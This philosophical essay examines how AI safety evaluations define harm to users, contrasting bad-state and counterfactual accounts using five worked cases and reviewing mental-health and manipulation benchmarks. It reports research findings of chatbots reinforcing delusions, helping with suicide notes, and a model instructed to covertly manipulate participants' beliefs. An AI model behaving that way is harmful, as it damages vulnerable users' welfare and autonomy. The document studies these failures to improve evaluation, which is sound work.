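# Defining harm to users in AI safety evaluations: bad states and counterfactual comparison

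## What a harm score is, and two ways to define harm

An evaluation of harm to users estimates how much an AI system harms the people who interact with it. Much of the recent work concerns chatbots built on large language models, which people use for homework, medical questions and, increasingly, company. Any such evaluation needs a system, a user, a record of what happened, and a rule that turns the record into a number. The rule contains the definition of harm, so two evaluators who define harm differently can get very different numbers from the same record.

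*Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues, 2026) is one of the larger evaluations of this kind, with ten leading models and 48,540 conversations. In each conversation, a language model played a persona (a teenager or an adult in a particular situation) for six turns with the model under test. Another language model, the judge, then classified the transcript by whether a specified behaviour occurred. When a student wants help with an assignment, for example, guiding the student toward their own solution counts as good behaviour, and doing the task for them counts as bad. The models showed the good behaviours in 68.7% of the relevant tests but avoided the bad ones in only 53.1%.

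Other evaluators use other rules. In *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health*, Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues (2026) had their judge model rate chatbots' replies on scales from 1 to 10. The *VERA-MH Concept Paper* (2025) uses categories ranging from best practice to actively damaging. In *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (2026), the judge marks each reply to a user at risk as recognizing the risk, partially recognizing it or missing it. If at least 60% of those replies recognize the risk, the conversation normally counts as "recognized". Otherwise, each recognition earns one point and each partial recognition half a point, and an average of at least 0.15 puts the conversation in the "partially recognized" class. A conversation with four recognitions, three partial recognitions and three misses averages (4 + 0.5 × 3)/10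 = 0.55, so it falls in the same class as one with three partial recognitions and seven misses, which averages 0.15.

Simulated users cost little, and testing with them hurts nobody. But Liu, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Users, Real Differences*, compared them with about a thousand real conversations and found that they tend to leave out the friction that real people bring to a chat, which could make evaluations too optimistic. A more basic limit is that simulated users have no life after the conversation in which they could take the advice, lose sleep over it or recover.

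For that reason, the numbers so far are all conduct scores, meaning they rate what the system said or did, regardless of what happened to the user afterwards. Conduct scores are useful because developers can change a system's conduct, but they don't yet measure harm. A reckless answer that could kill a user who acts on it does no harm to one who ignores it. To score harm, an evaluator needs to know something about how the user's life went and needs a definition of harm. Diberardino, Baleshta and Stark (2024), in *Algorithmic Harms and Algorithmic Wrongs*, found that the overwhelming majority of articles on harm from algorithms never define the word.

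### Being badly off and being worse off

Philosophers have defined it in many ways, but two families of definition dominate, and each suggests a rule for scoring.

One way to define harm is by counting bad states. Under this rule, a system harms a user when it causes the user to be in a bad state, such as an hour of panic or a month of depression, and each such state raises the score. Johansson and Risberg point out in *A Simple Analysis of Harm* that "bad state" can mean a state worse than the one before it, a state the person would have been better off without, or an intrinsically bad state. An intrinsically bad state is bad for the person in itself, apart from its effects and without comparison to anything else. Only this last reading keeps comparison out of the rule, so a state-based score counts intrinsically bad states. The philosopher Elizabeth Harman gives a list of them, quoted in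 *In Defense of Non-Comparative Harm*, as "pain, mental or physical discomfort, disease, deformity, disability, or death". *In Defense of Non-Comparative Harm* supports Harman's general approach but argues that it risks perpetuating ableism and should be changed, and many philosophers deny that being dead is an intrinsically bad state.

The other rule is the counterfactual comparative account, under which an event harms someone if and only if they would have been better off without it. *A Defense of the Counterfactual Comparative Account of Harm* (2012) words this as "things go worse for her than they otherwise would have". A comparative score is the amount of welfare the user lost relative to what would have happened otherwise, where welfare means how well a life goes for the person living it. The evaluator has to specify that alternative, called the baseline. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions*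 (Knox, Bradford and colleagues, 2025) applies this approach to chatbots that people treat as friends or partners, using two baselines, a world without the companion and a world with a more responsibly designed one. Under this definition, a jealous companion that talks its user out of seeing other people could harm the user if a better-designed companion would not have left them isolated. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) notes that prominent mathematical definitions of harm in AI research are also counterfactual.

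Unruh (2022), in *A Hybrid Account of Harm*, describes the contrast as being badly off versus being worse off. A person can easily be one without the other. Rabenberg (2015), in *Harm*, discusses a genius whose brain injury leaves them with average intelligence. That is not a bad state to be in, but the genius is clearly worse off. Conversely, a doctor might bring a very sick patient halfway back to health, leaving the patient still badly off but better off than they would have been without treatment.

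Both rules require harm to have a cause. Northcott (2015), in *Harm and Causation*, takes this requirement to separate harm from mere badness: blindness is bad, but calling it a harm draws attention to whatever caused it. If a user was miserable before opening the chatbot, and the chatbot neither caused nor prolonged that misery, the misery adds nothing to the chatbot's harm score.

### Distinctions that affect the count

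*Harm* (de Villiers-Botha, 2018) introduces the distinction between extrinsic and intrinsic harm with two examples. Being hit by a bus is extrinsically harmful, because of what it brings about, whereas pain seems intrinsically harmful, or bad for its own sake. Nearly all the harmful things a chatbot does to people are extrinsically harmful. An insult, for example, harms the reader only if it leads to something like humiliation or a sleepless night. An evaluator who counts both the insult and the humiliation has counted one harm twice. Knox and colleagues try to separate the two kinds in their list of harms from AI companions. They classify lower emotional well-being, deception and death as intrinsic harms, and lost time and money as instrumental harms, which are bad only because they leave a person less able to get good things and avoid bad ones. They take no position on whether every item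 is in the right group.

An event can also harm someone in one respect without harming them overall. De Villiers-Botha gives the example of a successful operation, in which the incision is harmful taken alone but the patient ends up better off than without the surgery. She suspects that the distinction is confused, and that it may be more accurate to say that the surgeon does harm the patient and is justified in doing so. Rabenberg describes a drug that cures a paralysed left hand but paralyses the right little finger, and thinks that giving someone this drug harms them even though it benefits them greatly. A comparative score for the whole life nets the finger against the hand, so it counts the drug as a benefit. To record the harm to the finger, an evaluator has to score each part of the person's welfare separately. Whether an event counts as a harm can also depend on the period considered.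 Northcott describes a television hero who loses his legs in an accident and then receives artificial ones that work better than the originals. Northcott says that whether the accident harms him depends on whether one is asking about his welfare just after the accident or over the longer run, and that either question is legitimate so long as one says which it is.

Harm is also different from wrongdoing. Diberardino and colleagues take this point from the legal philosopher Joel Feinberg, for whom to wrong someone is to treat them unjustly. If an automated system justifiably selects an employee for a layoff, the employee may be seriously harmed but not wronged. Similarly, a correctly calculated dose of radiation harms a cancer patient's body without wronging anyone. Some wrongs also do no harm, and a reckless reply that the user ignores is plausibly one of them. Earthquakes harm people without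 being capable of wrongdoing, so nobody has to decide whether a chatbot is a moral agent before scoring the harm it does. Conduct scores are closer to judgments of wrongdoing, because they measure replies against a standard of how a chatbot ought to behave.

### What makes a life go well

Both rules depend on some idea of welfare, the state-based rule to identify bad states and the comparative rule to judge which of two lives went better. Philosophers usually sort theories of welfare into three families, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* describes.

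Hedonists hold that welfare is the balance of pleasure over pain. The view goes back at least to Plato's *Protagoras*. Jeremy Bentham, one of its best-known modern defenders, held that an experience counts for more the longer it lasts and the more intense it is. The standard objection is Robert Nozick's experience machine, which would give you whatever experiences you most value, such as the experience of writing a great novel, for the rest of your life, without your knowing that none of it was real. Many people would refuse to plug in, and they take this as evidence that something besides experience matters.

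On a desire theory, welfare consists in getting what one wants. The theory can explain why life in the experience machine falls short, since someone who wants to write a novel does not want merely to seem to write one. But it also implies that satisfying desires that are not worth having makes a life better. Derek Parfit imagined a drug that gives no pleasure but creates a strong craving for itself every morning, and is always free and easy to get. Someone who starts taking it will satisfy one more strong desire every day, but it is hard to see how their life is any better for it. Defenders reply by giving priority to desires about one's life as a whole, or to the desires that a fully informed person would have.

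Objective list theorists hold that some things, such as knowledge and friendship, are good for people for reasons other than being pleasant or wanted. Critics find this elitist because it allows that something could be good for a person who neither enjoys nor wants it. Some theorists respond with a hybrid view, in which the items on the list benefit a person only if that person enjoys or wants them.

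Suppose a lonely person spends every evening with an AI companion, enjoys it, believes the companion loves them, and gradually stops calling their friends. A hedonist weighs the pleasant evenings against any later loneliness. A desire theorist has to find out whether the person wanted to be loved or only to feel loved. On most objective-list theories, losing the friendships is bad for the person even if they never miss them. Knox and colleagues' list of harms includes deception, reduced autonomy and poorer human relationships, none of which a hedonist would accept as bad in itself.

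Theorists of all three kinds agree that wealth is good only as a means and that welfare can be negative. The Happier Lives Institute's *The philosophy of wellbeing* (2025) makes the first point, which implies that a loss of money matters for welfare through its effects on the rest of a person's life. As for the second, someone in terrible and permanent agony has, in the words of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a life that is "worse for them than no life at all", so it is natural to write welfare as a number with 0 as the neutral point.

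### Five users

The two rules are easiest to compare on cases where all the facts are known. Consider five hypothetical users of an AI system, each followed for up to 100 weeks. Each user's welfare is scored weekly, with +3 for an ordinary, fairly good week.

| User | What the system does | What happens | What would have happened otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Sends a cruel reply | 2 weeks at −4, then 98 weeks at +3 | 100 weeks at +3 |
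| B | Gives a wrong answer about medicine, which B follows | Painless death at once | 100 weeks at +3 |
| C | Gives bad advice, which costs C half of a windfall | 100 weeks at +5 | 100 weeks at +6 |
| D | Tells D, correctly, that a symptom needs checking | 2 frightened weeks at −4, then 98 weeks at +3 | 20 weeks at +3, then death |
| E | Gives the same wrong answer as B got, which E follows | Painless death at once | E reads the same wrong answer on a website that evening, follows it and dies |

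The numbers take the theory of welfare as settled. They also fill in the last column, which nobody can observe for a real person.

User A is the case most people have in mind when they talk about a chatbot harming someone. The system does something nasty, and the user feels terrible for a while. Each of the other users adds a complication. B and C never have a bad moment. C's worst week is better than A's best one, and philosophers disagree about whether people like C are harmed. Rabenberg thinks a billionaire who loses a thousand dollars suffers a small harm, while Seana Shiffrin, a critic of comparative definitions, thinks the billionaire suffers none. D would not have had the symptom checked in time without the fright. E would have died that day with or without the system.

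A and D live through the same weeks, so any rule based only on what happened to the user must give them the same score, even though the reply to A helped no one and the reply to D gave D another eighty weeks of life. B and E also live through the same weeks as each other, and differ only in the last column of the table. A conduct score would distinguish A from D, because the reply to A was cruel and the reply to D was sound advice. It could not distinguish B from E, because they received the same answer.

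## What current evaluations of chatbots record

Nearly all the leading evaluations of harm to users from 2025 and 2026 score the chatbot's conduct, so their results would not reliably distinguish B from E. Five of them show the range. VERA-MH, developed at the mental health company Spring Health, tests how chatbots respond to users at risk of suicide. Bentley, Belli and colleagues (2026) compared its scores with clinicians' scores in *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*. SIM-VAIL, a framework built by Weilnhammer and colleagues, covers five kinds of psychological vulnerability. Transluce, a San Francisco nonprofit that studies AI behaviour, published a much larger evaluation of chatbots and mental health crises in August 2026. *Safe for Whom?* (Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues, 2025) examined ordinary advice about health and money. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026)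 tested one of Google's own models in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, the only one of the five in which real people talked to the chatbot.

| Evaluation | Users | Judge | Scale | What the score measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VERA-MH (Bentley and colleagues) | 10 simulated adults, in 90 conversations with 3 models | Language models, checked against 6 clinicians | Three grades, from best practice to high potential for harm, on 5 questions | Conduct |
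| SIM-VAIL (Weilnhammer and colleagues) | 30 simulated users, in 810 conversations with 9 models | Language models, checked against 27 doctors | 1 to 10 on 13 dimensions | Conduct |
| Transluce | 157 simulated users, in over 50,000 conversations with 77 model variants | Language models, checked against human labels | Share of conversations that show each of 14 behaviours | Conduct |
| *Safe for Whom?* (Kempermann and colleagues) | 72 written profiles, paired with replies from 3 models | A language model | 1 (highly dangerous) to 7 (exceptionally safe) | Predicted harm if the user follows the advice |
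| Manipulation study (Akbulut and colleagues) | 10,101 real participants, one model | A language model for the chatbot's tactics; participants' own answers and choices for the effects | Share of replies with a manipulative tactic; odds of a change compared with a control group | Conduct, and changes in belief and behaviour |

None of the five measures the user's welfare, before or after.

### Rating replies to people in crisis

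In VERA-MH, a language model plays a user from a profile written by clinicians, which sets the user's level of suicide risk and how openly they talk about it. After at most 20 turns, a judge applies a rubric with five questions: whether the chatbot notices signs of risk, asks about them, directs the user to human help, holds a supportive conversation, and respects the limits of what an AI should do. The judge grades each question by the worst thing the chatbot did, so a warm and attentive chatbot that never asks a user at risk about their safety gets "High Potential for Harm" on the second question. This was the most common serious failing, and the judge found it in half of the 90 conversations.

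Three clinicians independently graded each conversation. Their agreement was 0.77, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The automated judge scored 0.81 against the clinicians' majority verdict, and three other models that Bentley and colleagues tried as judges scored between 0.77 and 0.82. These figures are good for a subject on which clinicians often disagree, but in the most common type of disagreement between two clinicians, 27.5% of the total, one chose the best grade and the other chose the worst. Depending on the model, the judge also missed 15% to 23% of the cases that the clinicians had graded worst. All six clinicians worked for Spring Health and had trained on the rubric, which may have made them agree more than outsiders would.

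High agreement is evidence that clinicians and models apply the rubric in the same way, but not that the rubric tracks harm. Bentley and colleagues write that they don't yet know whether its results carry over to real users' outcomes. Clinicians found the simulated users mostly realistic as people with mental health problems but only somewhat realistic in how they wrote. How openly the simulated users discussed their distress matched their profiles in just 36.5% of ratings.

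Weilnhammer and colleagues looked for slower failures. Each of their simulated users has one of five vulnerabilities (depression, psychosis, mania, obsessive–compulsive disorder or insecure attachment) and wants one of six things from the chatbot, such as reassurance or permission to do something risky. They worry that a chatbot can do damage by being supportive in ways that would be fine with most people. For example, reassuring an anxious person is usually kind, but someone with obsessive–compulsive disorder may seek more and more reassurance, and giving it can keep the disorder going. The simulated users also have instructions to draw the chatbot into such failures, so the scores measure how well it resists this pressure, not how often it fails ordinary users.

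Chatbots behaved worst with simulated psychosis and mania and best with obsessive–compulsive disorder. On a ten-point scale for concerning behaviour, where 1 means none, Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 1.02. GPT-5 came next at 3.02, and Grok 4 did worst. Newer models have since replaced all nine chatbots tested. Scores rose as conversations went on, though in some conversations the chatbot behaved badly and then recovered. A test that stops after one reply would not detect either pattern.

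Human raters agreed with each other less than they did in VERA-MH. The correlation between two doctors rating the same exchange was 0.41, and the correlation between the judge's ratings and the doctors' was 0.49. The two studies use different statistics, so the numbers aren't directly comparable, but "how concerning is this reply, from 1 to 10?" presumably leaves more room for opinion than a checklist of what the reply contains.

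A chatbot rated on thirteen dimensions might improve on one and get worse on another. Weilnhammer and colleagues raise the possibility, which they didn't measure, that making a chatbot more empathetic so that it assists with fewer harmful plans could also make users more dependent on it. In their data, the dimensions mostly moved together, and a single underlying factor accounted for 62.4% of the variation between conversations. If a developer did face such a trade-off, the ratings wouldn't be enough to resolve it. Dependence and risky assistance are each rated from 1 to 10, but the developer would also need to know how much worse a point on each scale makes someone's life.

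Transluce's results are the most recent and cover models released up to July 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic gave Transluce anonymised data on how people talk to ChatGPT and Claude about mental health, to make its simulated users more realistic. Transluce found almost no cases of the newest models endorsing or facilitating suicide. Those models reinforced delusions or mania in roughly 2% to 36% of conversations, depending on the model, compared with 69% to 82% for GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5. Most evaluators, including Weilnhammer and colleagues, test models through the interface meant for software developers. Transluce also tested the consumer apps and found that they were not generally safer than the developer interface, apart from showing banners that list crisis resources.

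Many of the remaining problems arise when a model treats the user's situation as a task to complete. Recent models still help with creative writing when the details suggest that it is about the user's own suicide, and they occasionally help with a farewell note. According to Axios' *Study* (2026), a model may now urge the user to seek support and supply the requested text in the same reply. Older models were more likely to supply the text without expressing concern, so this is a limited improvement.

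Transluce scores the urging and the supplying as separate behaviours, which seems right, since nobody can tell from the reply which will matter more. Whether the reply as a whole harms the user depends on which part they act on and what they would have done without the reply. Transluce describes only half of its 14 behaviours as having a well-understood effect on people in crisis. The other half, which include creative writing about suicide, are more exploratory. The evidence is therefore weakest for some of the behaviours that the newest models still show.

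### Replacing one message

Weilnhammer and colleagues also ran two experiments that work much like the comparative rule, because they compared what a chatbot did with what it would have done if one message had been different. In roughly 500 conversations, they found the first reply that the judge had scored at 7 or higher. For the first experiment, a language model rewrote the user's message just before that reply to make it calmer, and the chatbot then answered both the original message and the rewritten one. The chatbot answered the original again because its replies vary from one run to the next, so a reply chosen for its high score would probably have scored lower on a second try even if the message stayed the same. The replies to the calmer messages were much less concerning than the new replies to the originals.

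In the second experiment, the researchers left the user's message alone, replaced the chatbot's reply with a safer one, and let both versions of the conversation continue. The chatbot's next reply was less concerning in the version with the safer reply. They estimated the difference at about 0.4 points on the ten-point scale, and it lasted through the five replies that followed.

It seems, then, that one bad reply makes the next ones worse, and that a developer who catches it early can expect some benefit for the rest of the conversation. But the experiments compare only the chatbot's conduct. Let S be the judge's score for a later reply, and let W be the user's welfare over the following weeks. The second experiment estimates

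S(original reply) − S(safer reply),

whereas a comparative harm score for the original reply, with the safer one as the baseline, would be

W(safer reply) − W(original reply).

Calculating the second quantity from the first requires knowing how much a more concerning reply lowers the welfare of the person who reads it. Evaluators can't learn this from a simulated user, because it has no life after the conversation, and even its next message comes from a language model still instructed to provoke a failure.

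### Predicting what advice would do

Kempermann and colleagues tried to measure how safe advice is for a particular user "when acted upon", because the same advice can be fine for one person and ruinous for another. They wrote questions about health and personal finance that almost anyone might ask, and collected answers from GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Health and finance professionals created profiles of people with low, medium and high vulnerability. A highly vulnerable person might have a low income, large debts, a chronic illness and nobody to help them. Another language model scored the answers from 1 to 7, once for a generic user and once for the person in the profile. The score reflected how likely and how severe any harm would be, and whether the answer contained adequate safeguards.

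For a generic user, the answers scored about 5, or "safe". When the scoring took the user's profile into account, the same answers scored 5 to 6 for people with low vulnerability but only 3, "somewhat unsafe", for people with high vulnerability. For people in between, the profile barely changed the scores for financial advice and lowered the scores for health advice by about a point. The wording of the answers was the same each time, so a score that depended only on conduct would not have changed.

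The problem shrinks but doesn't go away when users mention their circumstances. Kempermann and colleagues added one, three or five facts about the user to the question, which raised the score for highly vulnerable users from 3 to almost 4, still about a point below the score for a generic user. Choosing the facts better didn't help. Of the five facts that professionals considered most relevant to giving safe health advice, an average of 4.5 were also among the five that users said they were most likely to mention.

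The scores come from a judge that nobody has checked against human experts, so the direction of the effect is more trustworthy than its size. They also leave out whether people would follow the advice. The expected harm from a reply is roughly

P(user follows it) × P(bad result if they do) × severity of the result,

and "when acted upon" sets the first factor to 1. That can reverse a ranking. Suppose one reply has a 20% chance of costing the user a month's rent if they follow it, but sounds so odd that only 10% of users do. Another has a 5% chance of the same result, but is so persuasive that 60% follow it. The second reply is safer when acted upon, yet it costs 3% of users a month's rent, while the first costs only 2% of them that much.

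Kempermann and colleagues also don't say which definition of harm they use. They mention "potential financial, psychological, or physical harm", which could mean that users end up badly off or that they end up worse off than they would have been otherwise. The difference is large for vulnerable users. Someone with heavy debts might follow a chatbot's advice and still have heavy debts a year later, but smaller ones than they would have had without it. A judge that compares outcomes should conclude that the advice helped, while one that looks for bad states will find a year of financial distress and may blame the advice. The drop from 5 to 3 could mean that the advice is more dangerous for vulnerable people, but it could also be partly because the judge gives lower marks when the person in the profile is likely to have a hard time whatever the advice. I would guess that both are happening,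 but the ratings can't separate them.

### Process harm and outcome harm

Akbulut and colleagues define manipulation as influence that bypasses a person's ability to reason, for example by misrepresenting the facts or exploiting a bias. They think it can harm people in two ways. Process harm lies in the attempt itself, because the manipulator is trying to subvert the other person's capacity to decide for themselves. Outcome harm occurs only if the attempt changes what the person believes or does in a way that is bad for them.

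To estimate process harm, Akbulut and colleagues counted how often the chatbot used any of eight manipulative tactics, such as appeals to guilt or a false sense of urgency. To estimate outcome harm, they ran nine experiments in the United Kingdom, the United States and India, on public policy, investing and health supplements. Participants gave an opinion on a scale from 0 to 100. Two groups then discussed the topic with Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden goal of steering them toward one side. For one group, the researchers instructed the chatbot to use manipulative tactics. For the other, they gave no such instructions and told it not to deceive anyone. A control group instead read cards that favoured one side. Everyone then gave their opinion again and had a chance to act on it, for instance by staking a small bonus on the investment strategy they had chosen.

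Akbulut and colleagues counted manipulative tactics only in the conversations about public policy. The chatbot used at least one in 30.3% of its replies when told to manipulate and in 8.8% when not. But the two versions didn't differ significantly in how well they persuaded people on public policy, and both did better than the cards. In the investing experiments, the version told to manipulate was better at strengthening views that people already held, but no better at reversing them or at getting people to stake their bonus. In the health experiments, the version not told to manipulate was less likely than the cards to strengthen people's views. Some tactics may backfire. Appeals to fear and guilt were correlated with less persuasion, and disparaging other groups with more, but these correlations don't show that the tactics caused the difference.

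Whether process harm counts as harm depends on the definition. Suppose a chatbot tries to frighten someone into buying a supplement and they are unaffected. They are no worse off than they would have been without the attempt, so it did not harm them on the counterfactual comparative account, and they do not seem to be in an intrinsically bad state either. An objective list theorist who includes autonomy on the list could say that successful manipulation harms a person even when it leads them to a better choice, but a failed attempt seems to leave their autonomy intact. Failed attempts look more like harmless wrongs in Feinberg's sense. Developers have good reason to count them, but an evaluator who adds them to a harm score is combining harms with wrongs that may be harmless.

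The measure of outcome harm also doesn't show whether participants ended up worse off. It records whether they changed their beliefs or behaviour, and the change may have been good for them. The chatbot argued for a stable fund with some participants and for a risky one with others, and a participant who moved toward either might have been right to do so. Akbulut and colleagues couldn't easily have measured real harm, because it would be unethical to cause it. They had invented all the funds and supplements, so no participant's investment could later fail. They fairly describe the changes in belief and behaviour as a proxy for outcome harm.

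### The limits of transcripts

Akbulut and colleagues argue that tests without real people are insufficient for studying manipulation, because a manipulative attempt succeeds only if someone changes their mind. The argument also applies to other harms, since a transcript doesn't show what the user did after closing the app, how they felt the next day, or what they would have done if they had never opened it. Short tests can also miss harms that develop slowly. Clinicians have described users who drift into delusions or a suicidal crisis over days or weeks, while a conversation in SIM-VAIL lasts at most ten turns.

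Evaluators sometimes fill the gap by inferring what a user would feel. Judd, Vaz and colleagues (2026), in *Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk*, found that the model OLMo-2-32b became less likely to invite further conversation as users gave more signs of suicide risk. This goes against clinical best practice, and they warn that it may make people feel dismissed or abandoned. The warning is plausible, but it is a prediction based on the model's replies. Some users might feel abandoned, while others might turn to a person who can help them more.

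Evaluations that use real conversations or involve experts still score models' responses, not the effects of those responses on users. DelusionEval (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) gives models the earlier part of real users' conversations, which avoids the problem of unrealistic simulated users, but it scores new replies that no real user received. More than 80 licensed mental health experts helped develop the benchmark described in OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026), which evaluates models' responses across a much wider range of conversations than emergencies. In ImpactBench, the majority of experts agreed with the automated judge in 83.3% of the cases that Archiwaranguprok and colleagues had them review, but the experts were judging the models' behaviour and not its impact on anyone.

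The main reply to these criticisms is that developers can test a model's conduct before they release it. Akbulut and colleagues make this point themselves, and it is a strong one. Nobody should expose people in crisis to an untested chatbot to see what happens, and waiting for outcomes means waiting until harm has been done. Simulation also allows cleaner comparisons between models. Transluce can put the same simulated user in front of 77 model variants, whereas conversations with real users always differ.

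I find this a convincing case for testing conduct, but a weaker case for treating the results as measurements of harm, because that requires conduct to predict outcomes. Akbulut and colleagues hoped that manipulative tactics might predict manipulative success, so that developers could measure the tactics instead. They found no consistent relationship. That is one study of one model, and the link could well be stronger for conduct such as encouraging suicide, but establishing such a link requires trials that follow users' welfare over time.

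Until then, conduct scores rest on judgments about harm that evaluators make when they write the rubric. In VERA-MH, a chatbot that asks a user about suicide for no good reason gets the middle grade at worst, while one that fails to ask when there are signs of risk gets the lowest. This ranking is probably right, but it depends on the judgment that the distress or annoyance of an unnecessary question is a small harm compared with the risk of missing someone in danger. Weilnhammer and colleagues say more explicitly that the relevant test is whether chatbots avoid conversational patterns known to be harmful, not whether they do at least as well as an untrained human. But without the chatbot, a user may well have talked to an untrained human, and many users would have talked to nobody. A chatbot could therefore score badly on SIM-VAIL and still leave some users better off than they would have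 been without it.

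## Scoring harm by the bad states a system causes

Of the two main ways to define harm, the simpler one to apply counts the bad states that a system causes. Philosophers call this the causal account of harm. Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2024), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, give the structure that its many versions share. An event harms a person if and only if there is some state of affairs such that

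1. the event causes that state, and
2. the state is a harm for the person.

The versions differ over what makes a state a harm. Zhou (2024), in *What it means for an event to harm*, compares the state with how the person was doing before the event. Carlson, Johansson and Risberg's paper *Causal Accounts of Harming* gives a counterexample, which Johansson and Risberg retell. A boy is recovering from a long illness when his mother gives him a drug that makes some of his symptoms permanent. He ends up as well off as he was before the drug, yet she has surely harmed him. On another version, a state is a harm if the person would have been better off without it. Johansson and Risberg think this counts too much as harm. In their example, Batman gives Robin a very good set of golf clubs, but would otherwise have given him an even better set. Robin would have been better off without the state of owning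 the very good clubs, so this version implies that Batman's present harms him.

Beckers and colleagues also describe what the philosopher Suits calls the causal-intrinsic badness account, on which a state is a harm only if it is intrinsically bad for the person. This account handles both cases well, because the boy's symptoms are bad for him regardless of how he felt last month, and there is nothing bad about owning very good golf clubs.

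### Why Harman leaves comparison out

In *Harming as Causing Harm*, Harman (2009) argues that causing someone any of the bad states on her list, from pain to death, is enough to harm them, whether or not they would otherwise have been better off.

Harman's main reason is that some actions seem to harm people who would not have existed without them. In one of her cases, a woman has a temporary condition, and any child she conceives now will be blind. If she waits three months, she will have a different child, who can see. In another, a government adopts a lax policy on nuclear waste, and centuries later many people die young of cancer. But the policy also changes where people work and whom they meet, so those particular people would never have been born under a stricter one. The blind child and the cancer patients have lives worth living and would not otherwise have existed, so they are not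 worse off than they would have been. If harm requires making someone worse off, then none of them is harmed. Harman thinks it is much more plausible that they are harmed.

A chatbot's users would almost always exist whatever it said to them, so this argument has little direct bearing on how chatbots are scored. Harman's discussion of surgery is more relevant. Harman (2004), in *Can We Harm and Benefit in Creating?*, holds that a surgeon who removes a swollen appendix harms the patient but has a good enough reason to do so, much as de Villiers-Botha suspects. Many people would deny the harm because the patient would have been worse off without the operation. Harman replies that it is clear only that the surgeon does nothing wrong. She adds in the later paper that the harm explains why surgery is a last resort.

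She also considers the objection that "bad" can only mean "worse than something". Even if that is true, the comparison need not be with what would have happened otherwise. It could be with life in a normal, healthy bodily state, a standard that stays the same whatever the surgeon does.

### The five users' scores

An evaluator who counts only bad experiences can write the rule as a formula. If w(t) is the user's welfare in week t, then

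state-based score = sum of max(0, −w(t)) over the weeks that the system made bad.

A week at −4 adds 4, and a week at 0 or above adds nothing. The formula is narrower than Harman's list, which would also include a disease the patient never notices.

| User | Bad weeks that the system caused | State-based score |
|---|---|---|
| A (cruel reply) | 2 weeks at −4 | 8 |
| B (fatal advice) | None | 0 |
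| C (lost half of a windfall) | None | 0 |
| D (warning about a symptom) | 2 weeks at −4 | 8 |
| E (fatal advice, would have died anyway) | None | 0 |

A's score is 4 + 4 = 8. The 98 good weeks that follow don't reduce it, because good weeks never offset bad ones. D also scores 8, because D's two weeks of fear were as unpleasant as A's two weeks of humiliation. C has no bad weeks, since C's welfare never falls below +5. B and E have none either, because they die immediately and painlessly, so the system gets a perfect score for killing B. Johansson and Risberg write that the intrinsic version of the causal account arguably fails because it counts painless killing as harmless. Harman's list of bad states includes death, but its inclusion is disputed.

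### Advantages of counting bad states

The rule is attractive because it uses the life the user actually had. A comparative score for C depends on how much happier C would have been with the whole windfall, and a comparative score for D depends on how long D would have lived without the warning. The state-based score requires neither estimate, although the evaluator still has to establish that the system caused the bad weeks.

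Scoring harm by bad states also suits the data that evaluators can most easily collect. Questionnaires about depression and anxiety typically ask how often someone has had certain symptoms over the past week or two. The answers describe bad states, so an evaluator can add them up fairly directly. People would give much less reliable answers if asked how that period would have gone had they never opened the app.

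Defenders of the rule also point out that it does not treat every failure to help as a harm. In the standard example, discussed in *Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022), Alice decides not to give Bob a set of golf clubs he would have enjoyed. Bob would have been better off with them, so a simple comparison implies that she harmed him. But being without golf clubs is not a bad state, so the state-based rule scores Alice's decision 0. *In Defense of Non-Comparative Harm* counts this among the main advantages of Harman's approach.

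This advantage is limited, because the rule excuses failures to help only when the user was doing fine without help. Harman assumes that an action causes an event if the event would not have occurred without the action. Suppose a chatbot refuses to talk to a depressed user whom it could have helped, and the user spends another five weeks at −3. On Harman's assumption, the refusal caused those five weeks of suffering, so it scores 15. That score may be right, since a refusal can be a serious failing in a system that people turn to in a crisis.

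### The robbed lottery winner

Richens and colleagues object that people can be harmed without ending up in a bad state. If you win the lottery and someone steals half of the prize, the thief has arguably harmed you, even though having half a jackpot is not a bad state. User C's case is similar, except that C loses the money through bad advice.

Someone could reply that the winner suffers no harm, as Shiffrin says of the billionaire who loses a thousand dollars. Rabenberg reports that one of her reasons is that if every loss were a harm, taking undeserved wealth from the rich to achieve equality would necessarily harm them, which she finds troubling. Rabenberg accepts that it would harm them but thinks the harm may be justified. Someone could also reply that the lottery case seems harmful only because theft is wrong. But Rabenberg points out that theft affects whether the victim has been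 wronged, and that the victim loses the same amount if the money disappears by accident. C's case supports him, because C loses a point of welfare every week for a hundred weeks even though no thief is involved.

Harman's better answer is that she never meant her list to be complete. She says that causing one of the listed states is enough for harm, but allows that there may be other ways to harm someone. For example, she takes no position on depriving people of goods they are entitled to. So the lottery case does not refute her. It does count against the state-based score, because a score must give every case a number, and giving 0 to everything not on the list treats the list as complete. A financial assistant that gave slightly bad advice to a million comfortable people could cost them a great deal and still have a perfect score. Unruh proposes a hybrid definition, which counts a person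 as harmed if they are either worse off or badly off. This covers C, but only by bringing back the comparison that the state-based rule was supposed to avoid.

### Where bad begins

Richens and colleagues also object that anyone who calls some states intrinsically bad has to pick a level of welfare below which everything counts as bad. The formula sets this threshold at 0. Harman sets it, roughly, at the normal healthy state for a member of one's species, which works well for burns and broken bones but less well for moods, since a normal healthy life contains a fair amount of sadness. Rabenberg considers giving each component of welfare, such as friendship or bodily health, its own threshold, which could vary with the person and their stage of life. This seems more realistic, but it requires the evaluator to set many thresholds instead of one.

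An evaluator could raise the line above +5 so that C's weeks count as harm, but then saving D's life would score as more harmful than being cruel to A. With the line at +6, each of C's hundred weeks adds 1, for a score of 100. A's two bad weeks are each 10 points below the line, so A's score is 20. (A's other weeks are also below the line, but the cruel reply didn't cause them.) D also gets 20 for the two frightened weeks, plus 3 for each of the eighty weeks that D would not have lived to see without the warning. D's total is 260, thirteen times A's.

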